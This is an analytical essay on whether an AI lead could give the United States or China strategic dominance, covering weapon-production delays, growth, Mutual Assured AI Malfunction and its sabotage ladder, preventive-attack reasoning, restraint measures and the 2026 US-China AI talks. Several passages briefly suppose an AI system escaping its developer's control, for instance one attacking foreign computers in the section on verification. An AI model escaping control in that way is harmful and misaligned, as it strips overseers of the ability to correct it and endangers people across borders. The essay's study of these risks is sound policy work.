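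Most weapons also need factories, materials and trials. Construction of the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design and three to build and test, and one country's AI is six months ahead of a rival's. If AI makes design ten times as fast but doesn't speed up building and testing, the total falls from 5 years to 3.2. The rival has equally good AI after six months, which leaves it 2.7 years to develop a response with that AI before the weapon exists.

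| Design | Building and testing | Total | When the rival's AI draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 4.5 years before the weapon is ready |
| 0.2 years (10 times faster) | 3 years | 3.2 years | 2.7 years before |
| 0.2 years | 0.3 years (10 times faster) | 0.5 years | As the weapon becomes ready |
| 0.2 years | 0.1 years (30 times faster) | 0.3 years | About ten weeks after |

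The conclusion reverses in the last row, where the weapon is in service before the rival has comparable AI. More generally, let AI make design *a* times as fast and building and testing *b* times as fast, and let the lead be *L* years. The weapon arrives first if

2/*a* + 3/*b* < *L*.

A state with a six-month lead that designs a weapon ten times as fast must also build and test it more than ten times as fast to have it ready before its rival catches up. If the lead grows to four years, faster design alone is enough, with 0.8 years to spare.

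Robots could speed up production, but many would have to be built first. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If the United States led in AI models and China led in factories, neither country would clearly have the advantage in producing weapons.

The rival's speed matters as much as the leader's. If the rival can respond effectively by moving launchers out of their garrisons or hanging nets over roads, it can do so within weeks, with or without advanced AI. If it needs a new class of submarine, 2.7 years is far too short. For this reason, Generous and colleagues see long construction times as a danger to the defender. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery defeats them all, but they acknowledge that this could provoke an arms race.

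Software is the main exception to these manufacturing delays, because a program that breaks into computers needs no factory. A state might be able to use a six-month lead in cyber capability almost at once, although a cyberattack alone would only temporarily disable a rival's ability to retaliate.

### Using the lead before rivals respond

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Yale political scientist Paul Bracken (2026) expects no technological advantage to last very long, because others copy it or invent something better. The American atomic monopoly and the advantage from the U-2 spy plane fit this pattern, but each lasted about four years. Nobody knows whether four years with superintelligence would be enough for a state to build surveillance or military dominance.

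Rivals can use satellite photographs to estimate how many chips a data centre holds, as Cottier and Bye did, but they cannot see a new training method. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. A rival could therefore miss a real breakthrough, and the leader could fail to recognise its own or doubt that it was large enough to justify risking the country's security.

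An American lead would belong mainly to companies. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025. Anthropic and the Pentagon have already fought over whether the armed forces could use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government determined to dominate other countries could probably compel its companies to help, but every month this took would shorten a lead of only three to nine months.

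The dominance doctrine also depends on a country being able to control superintelligence after building it. Many researchers doubt this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves a government less time for safety research and testing. If they are right, a country is least able to use its lead under the same conditions that make the lead most valuable. It could slow down for safety, but it would then lose part of its lead.

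### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without new weapons or an attack, by growing until its economy was larger than all the others combined. Tom Davidson of Forethought examined this route in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If AI can do most jobs, a country can expand its workforce by buying more chips and robots instead of waiting for its population to grow. The extra output would pay for still more chips and robots, so growth could keep accelerating.

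The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. The table shows how its share would change under different growth rates.

| American growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Time until the United States has half of world output | Time until it has 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 16 years | 49 years |
| 30% | 3% | 4.5 years | 14 years |
| 30% | 3% for three years, then 30% | Never, since its share stops at 41% | Never |

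The last row shows how much the result depends on other countries failing to adopt the same technology. If they catch up within three years, the United States ends up richer but still has less than half of the world's output. But if the United States and the rest of the world follow the same accelerating growth path three years apart, and output eventually doubles every year, the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's becomes eight times larger. The United States would then have about 74 per cent of world output. With a lead of only six months, it would have 33 per cent.

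A state would most plausibly keep its lead by outgrowing other economies, because it would not have to commit any single hostile act that other states could resist. Many of them would profit from trading with it even as they fell behind. But growth of 30 per cent a year would require power stations, mines and factories on an unprecedented scale, and no large economy has ever sustained that rate.

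Wealth does not automatically bring obedience, as American dealings with Russia have shown. A country with 90 per cent of world output could afford far more missiles, interceptors and sensors than all other countries combined, but it would still have to overcome the nuclear forces of states that refused to obey. It could much more easily buy cooperation, or cut off a reluctant state's access to AI services that its economy depended on.

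### Adoption instead of invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more power from spreading important technologies widely through its economy than from inventing them first. He says the most important technologies, such as electricity, have many uses and take decades to spread. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers largely because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools across many industries.

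Ding and Allan Dafoe extended this argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity gradually changed communications, command, logistics and weapons factories, rather than giving any army a single decisive weapon. Countries with strong industries gained the most. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to have similarly broad and delayed effects.

Project Maven fits this pattern, since it took nine years to go from analysing drone video to helping direct a major war. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan and other middle-ranking AI powers also hope that using AI widely will matter at least as much as inventing it.

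The best reason to think AI may spread faster than electricity did is that it can do some of the work of adoption itself. A factory in 1900 had to train electricians and rebuild its workshops, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system could write the software, redesign the process and teach the staff. Current systems can't do this reliably. Epoch gave six leading models eleven tasks from its own work, with about as much information as a new employee would get. The models did best at well-defined coding and data analysis, but Mantell and Stewart report that none reliably met Epoch's standards. If later models do, adoption could take years instead of decades, at least in office work, though factories and armies would still have to replace equipment.

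The diffusion view also makes the American lead of ninety-three days less important. If the result depends on which country puts good AI into more factories, ships and hospitals over twenty years, that lead matters very little, though it would matter a great deal if the first superintelligence decided everything.

### What the two governments say they want

The American government describes AI as a race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan is mostly about industry. The government aims to remove regulations, build data centres and power supplies, export American AI to allies and deny advanced chips to rivals. It expects the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards. These measures do not amount to a plan to impose America's will on nuclear-armed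 states. In 2024 an advisory commission to Congress went further and recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

China's main documents put more weight on adoption. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Neither document makes being first to AGI the national goal.

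Public documents are weak evidence of secret intentions, since a government seeking dominance would have good reason not to announce it. But Chinese behaviour is consistent with the documents. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American government that races because it assumes China is racing could create the competition it fears, as in a security dilemma.

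*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, reaches a similar but more cautious judgement about China. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI industry as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

CNAS assumes that AGI will arrive, without trying to predict whether it will, and uses what it calls informed speculation to explore what would follow. It concludes that neither country would automatically gain dominance by building AGI first. The winner would still have to apply AGI to particular tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and this might sometimes prove unworkable. AGI could increase a country's power through economic growth, influence over information, or new military capabilities, but it could also reduce that power if the country lost control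 of its systems or could not cope with the political effects at home.

The report also considers how the two countries' choices would change as they went from pursuing AGI to both having it. The trailing country would be in the most danger when only its rival had AGI or was about to get it. CNAS warns that nobody may be able to tell when that period has begun, because AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight. Among other steps, it advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if a country that loses the race still has time to catch up.

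## Threats and promises between AI rivals

Instead of trying to catch up, a country that falls behind in AI could sabotage the leader's work or bomb its data centres before the lead becomes decisive. The leader could try to prevent this by defending its projects, threatening to retaliate, or convincing its rivals that it will not use AI to threaten their survival.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

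*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of such threats. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

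The argument starts with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. A rival that keeps control of the system could use it to overturn nuclear deterrence and dictate terms. If the rival loses control, the system could kill people everywhere. Either outcome endangers the state's survival, so the state will act before the project succeeds. The rival should foresee this and hold back.

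*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "intelligence recursion", its term for AI research that no longer needs people, as the most worrying activity. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

The paper sets out the possible forms of interference as a ladder, from the least to the most violent.

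| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly corrupting its training or making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

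The paper compares covert sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and suggests that missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a saboteur could pass off an attack as bad luck.

### A prediction and a set of recommendations

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts how states will behave and also recommends what they should do, and either part could be right without the other. It predicts that any state that tries for a monopoly must expect interference, with or without a treaty, because AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. In this sense, it argues, MAIM is already the "default regime".

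The recommendations are meant to make this situation less dangerous. States should tell each other which activities would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should prepare better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They should also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots.

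More surprisingly, the paper calls for states to agree not to fortify their data centres, drawing on the ABM Treaty, in which the superpowers left themselves open to each other's missiles. Burying a data centre would be difficult in any case. The paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

There is little evidence so far for the prediction. Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's leading AI projects. Each may be deterred, may have kept its sabotage secret, or may not believe the other is close to dominance. The CNAS finding that AGI does not guide China's AI industry makes the last explanation plausible.

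Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis, critics of the proposal, doubt that governments have enough foresight to take aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare attacks on it. That is a good reason to expect preparations, but a serious attack would need an order from political leaders, who would first have to believe in the danger.

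### Whether a rival would notice in time

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens action before a rival's project succeeds, so it depends on knowing how far along the project is. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can know this (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

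Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although American agencies had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to report and be spread across many companies and sites. Finally, spying can raise tensions, because information about how close a rival is to superintelligence can also help the spying country build it.

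Overestimating a rival's progress is dangerous, and so is underestimating it. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. He also imagines them overlooking a new model design, so that China reaches superintelligence unopposed. Each government also knows that the other may act on a mistaken belief. American leaders have a reason to attack first if they think China is about to attack their data centres in the mistaken belief that the United States is close to superintelligence.

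Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause a war, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that rivals would fear each other's projects even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence, and that inspections would reduce the guesswork. This is a fair defence of the recommendations, but it does not support the prediction that sabotage will reliably stop a bid for dominance, because a state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed.

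The argument is stronger if superintelligence requires enormous amounts of compute, because satellites make that much compute hard to hide. But the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and run automated research the next, so a rival could count every chip correctly and still not know which task they were running.

### Where to draw the line

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it. "Do not build AGI" is a poor threshold because experts disagree about what would count as AGI, and Hendrycks and Khoja agree that such a vague threshold would not work. They propose using intelligence recursion instead. They argue that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems in a rival state were designing their successors without human help.

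They add that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, while the start of automated research would be harder to see. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably while people still directed it. Human involvement could shrink gradually until it was only a formality, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the research had become automated.

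The original paper also distinguishes two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others in conventional or cyber conflict but leave them able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that ability too. Only a strategic monopoly is dominance in the strict sense, and a rival has much less reason to risk war over subnuclear dominance. But the same automated research might lead to either, so a state that draws its red line at recursion could attack a project that would never have threatened nuclear deterrence.

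Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts are for months or years, and that states could set an earlier threshold for forbidden research if necessary. An earlier threshold would give more warning, but it would be harder for either government to accept because it would also rule out more ordinary research.

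### Whether sabotage would deter or only delay

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, point out a weakness in the threat of sabotage. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and suffers sabotage, so it may decide that it has nothing to lose by continuing.

Suppose that success is worth 100 to a state and that its project costs 10. If sabotage would destroy the project and do no other harm, continuing is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. If the saboteur would also inflict damage worth 90, that threshold falls to about 47 per cent. Extending the threat beyond the project makes it far more effective, but also escalates the conflict between the two states.

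Past sabotage has usually delayed a determined state's programme without ending it. Stuxnet disabled roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret nuclear weapons effort. Covert sabotage may also fail to deter, because a victim that blames a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve and starts again.

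Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a project. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It may avoid the riskiest methods, especially recursion, if it knows they would bring the harshest response. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses inspections despite repeated warnings, its rivals learn more about its intentions.

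Delay also matters more in AI than it did in Iran's nuclear programme, because the lead is so short. The best public American and Chinese models are about three months apart, so a three-month interruption could cancel the American advantage. China would then be level or slightly ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage Chinese projects. MAIM might therefore lead to a long series of attacks and counterattacks, each helping whichever country was behind. That would make dominance harder to achieve, but neither country would feel safe.

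### Data centres as targets

The war on Iran gave some evidence of how easily an enemy can damage a data centre. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from fighting the fires. Customers in the region lost access to cloud services.

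The attacks on Amazon's sites support the claim that ordinary data centres are vulnerable. A drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can disable equipment worth far more without making the building collapse. But these sites provided general computing services and were not known to be training leading AI models. Amazon could also advise customers to move their work to other regions, while a company that had concentrated its best chips at a single site would find it much harder to move its work.

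The attacks are poor evidence that a state would start a war to stop an AI project, because Iran was already fighting one. It was under heavy bombardment and was firing at many American-linked targets in the Gulf.

An attack by China on a data centre in Texas, or by the United States on one in Inner Mongolia, would be much more dangerous. Early-warning systems could not show whether an approaching long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. An attacker could smuggle in drones instead, as Ukraine did to attack Russian air bases, but the victim would still have to decide how to respond to an attack on its territory by another nuclear power.

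Cyberattacks are less likely to lead to war, but they still carry risk. The proposed escalation ladder includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centres, and those plants may also supply hospitals and homes. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid weakens their argument here. If American generals might treat the destruction of infrastructure as grounds for nuclear retaliation, a foreign government can't be sure that disabling a data centre's power supply would be treated as a limited act.

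Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. They think governments could come to see a bid for dominance as an act of war, just as they came to accept ideas about nuclear deterrence that would have seemed absurd in 1930. That may happen, but shared norms take time to develop. An American government that believed its data centres were curing diseases and strengthening the economy would regard a Chinese attack on them as aggression, however China justified it.

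### When leaders would attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have proposed a framework for judging when the race for advanced AI could lead to a preventive attack. In their framework, the decision to attack depends mainly on how much leaders expect a rival's AI to shift the balance of power, what they expect to gain and lose by attacking, and whether they see a better alternative.

A simple calculation shows how these expectations combine. Let *b* be the chance, in the leaders' judgement, that the rival's project will give it dominance, and *D* the loss they would suffer if it did. An attack would remove a share *s* of that risk and would have an expected cost *C*. Attacking looks better than waiting if

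*b* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

If *D* is 1,000, *s* is one half and *C* is 100, leaders attack once they think the chance of dominance is above 20 per cent. If the attack would remove only a tenth of the risk, because the rival could soon rebuild or had copied its model elsewhere, even certainty of dominance would not justify it. Nuclear weapons can also rule out an attack, by raising its cost. A 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would bring a loss of 10,000 adds 500 to *C*, and then even certainty would not justify an attack that removed half the risk.

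The formula uses the rival leaders' estimate of the chance that the project would bring dominance, not the true chance. Suppose the true chance is 1 per cent but they believe it is 30 per cent. They expect an attack to prevent a loss of 150 and cause them a loss of 100, so they attack. If they had known the true chance, they would have expected an attack to prevent a loss of only 5. The United States made an error of this general kind in 2003, when it invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed.

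Governments and companies can create danger just by exaggerating. An official who promises "unchallenged" dominance may only want funding for power stations, and a chief executive who predicts that nobody will catch up with the winner may only want investors. Foreign intelligence agencies read the same statements and may dismiss them as advertising, but it is safer for them to believe the claims.

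A rival may fear the leader's recklessness as much as its ambition. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a chance above 10 per cent of losing control of the AI rather than let a rival win. Other countries would share that risk without having agreed to it, so they could have a reason to attack even if they were certain the leader did not want to dominate them.

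RAND also published *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a mathematical study that treats the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the first, a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse by others or the loss of control over AI.

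These results follow from the values Root assigns to each outcome, not from observing officials in a simulated crisis. They are mainly useful for identifying which assumptions matter. Repetition makes things worse here, although it often helps players cooperate. That cooperation depends on players expecting to meet again, and a technology that might let one of them win for good removes that expectation.

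### Why growing power makes promises hard to believe

A threat deters only if it comes with a promise. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* that "stop or I will shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. The United States would gain nothing from restraint if China would sabotage American AI regardless, and China would gain nothing by waiting if the United States would use superintelligence against it as soon as it could.

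The leader's promise is harder to believe. Suppose the United States promises never to use AI to disarm China's nuclear forces. Today it has good reason to keep its word, because retaliation might harm it far more than breaking the promise would benefit it. In five years, its AI might be able to find and disable most of those forces. Breaking the promise might then bring larger benefits and weaker retaliation, so that the benefits outweigh the harm. China can foresee this change, so it can infer little from American good behaviour today about what the United States would do then.

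This is the mechanism behind Fearon's explanation of preventive war, and it works even if the promise is sincere. Elections add to the doubt, and so does authoritarian rule, because an authoritarian leader can abandon a promise without consulting anyone.

A promise of restraint does little to reassure a rival if aggressive governments would make it as readily as peaceful ones. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that the American government wants dominance. If 90 per cent of peaceful governments and 90 per cent of aggressive ones would promise restraint, an American promise leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. If the American government instead makes a sacrifice that 80 per cent of peaceful governments would make but only 20 per cent of aggressive ones would, the estimate falls to about 6 per cent.

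### How a leader could show restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper from February 2026, examines how a country that leads in AI could show that it will not use its lead to threaten other states' survival. The most convincing measures would limit what the leader can do later as well as reveal what it wants now.

| Measure | Why a rival might believe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rival's nuclear deterrent alone, for example by not building thousands of orbital interceptors | Satellites can see large weapons systems, which take years to build | AI might shorten those years, and software that finds hidden launchers is invisible |
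| Leave data centres open to sabotage | The rival can enforce the promise itself | A false alarm could lead to an attack |
| Share AI technology or compute | It reduces the lead on which dominance would depend | The rival could use them for weapons or for its own bid |
| Divide control among lawmakers, courts and companies | Many people would have to agree to break the promise, and some might object publicly | A government might override them in an emergency |
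| Give both countries the power to switch off dangerous projects | Neither could continue without the other | Either could use the switch to extort concessions |

The second measure connects promises with MAIM. A state that leaves its most important project exposed gives its rival something like a hostage, which makes its promise easier to believe because the rival does not have to rely on its goodwill. But the exposure has to last until the danger has passed, and a superintelligence able to defend its own data centres would end that exposure just when China most needed it.

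American policy currently makes it hard to reassure China about its deterrent. Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors would give China a reason to doubt any such assurance, even if the United States intended them only for North Korea. An assurance about AI would be more believable if American spending on missile defence were consistent with it.

Restraint also has to leave the leading country safe. If the United States shared its best models and then discovered that China was secretly preparing its own bid for dominance, it could not take the models back. The two countries can reduce this risk by taking small steps in turn, because neither loses much if the other fails to respond. But this takes time, and a government that expects superintelligence within two years may think it doesn't have enough.

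### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure rivals that they do not need to attack. The first two are the familiar methods of denial and punishment, while the third aims to reduce the fear that would cause an attack.

The strategies can interfere with one another, which is another case of the security dilemma. Guards, backup sites and better computer security make sabotage less attractive, but they may also look like preparation for a bid for dominance that nobody could stop. Threats of retaliation protect a data centre but make the state that owns it look more hostile. Reassurance avoids both problems, though it may leave the state exposed if the rival was planning to attack anyway.

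Mueller later helped develop an approach that relies mostly on protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than stake everything on winning the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops. They draw on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

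Frelinger and Mueller disagree with the MAIM proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues over whether states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to remain vulnerable so that nobody can seize a monopoly, while Frelinger and Mueller want enough resilience that an attack would not be worthwhile. The disagreement narrows when we consider what the state is protecting. Spreading ordinary computing across many sites, repairing power networks quickly and keeping nuclear forces hidden all help a country survive a rival's breakthrough without threatening anyone much. Burying one giant research project under a mountain is more alarming because it protects the activity that rivals fear.

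Resilience also weakens the motive for preventive attacks, because a government that expects to survive being second does not have to attack the country that is first. In the earlier calculation, resilience lowers *D*, the loss from the rival's success. If better defences cut *D* from 1,000 to 300, the belief needed to justify an attack rises from 20 to 67 per cent. Unlike a promise, this protection does not depend on the leading country's good faith, but it fails if superintelligence can defeat every defence a weaker country can prepare.

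### American and Chinese talks since May 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) noted that the two governments had held no official AI talks for more than two years.

The previous talks, in Geneva in May 2024, made little progress. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the United States aimed to manage specific risks, whereas China seemed to treat the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi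 affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

Expectations for the new dialogue were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The meeting took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Combining the two gives the AI talks senior attention but also ties them to arguments over tariffs and chips.

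Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which calls them an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name does not mean that the two countries have agreed to limit superintelligence. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

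On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's public summary of the agreement did not mention testing before release or human authority over important decisions.

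Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Each position suits that country's place in the AI race, because common limits favor the follower over the leader. Xi's appeal is therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits if it were ahead.

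Trump and Xi were warm towards each other in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", a reassurance that holds only while both men are in power. American restrictions on advanced chips remained in dispute, and the trade truce between the countries runs only until 10 January 2027. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

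### What either side could verify

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking foreign computers, a quick warning might stop the victim from treating the attack as deliberate. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning.

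Earlier hotlines between the United States and China give some reason to doubt that one for AI incidents would work. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too long for an attack that spreads through networks in minutes. China also did not use that link during the dispute over a suspected spy balloon in 2023. A government may stay silent to show anger or because its officials have not yet agreed on what to say, and both reasons would also apply to AI incidents.

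| Commitment | Agreed | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Almost nothing, because it concerns procedures inside secret command systems |
| Hold a government dialogue on AI | May and September 2026 | Whether the meetings take place |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Whether officials answer, but not whether they report every incident |
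| Sign a memorandum on military crisis communications | September 2026 | Whether both sides sign it and use the agreed contacts |

None of these commitments limits the size of a data centre, the automation of AI research or sabotage, so a government could honour all of them and still pursue dominance. They may reduce the risk that a misunderstanding leads to war, but they do not address the fear that a rival will misuse a growing lead.

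Verifying a limit on AI would need much closer inspection than satellites allow. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in place. Chips could also measure the delay in signals from several known points and report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. China would have to trust American-designed chips that reported to a foreign authority, and Huawei's chips would need an equivalent system that the United States trusted.

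Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. An inspector who could read a developer's code could detect automated research, but could also copy the developer's best methods. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in older arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI system inspect the code on site and report only whether the developer is complying. Unlike a human inspector, the system could be erased afterwards. But both countries would have to trust the software, and they would have to agree on what counts as a violation before any inspector could look for one.
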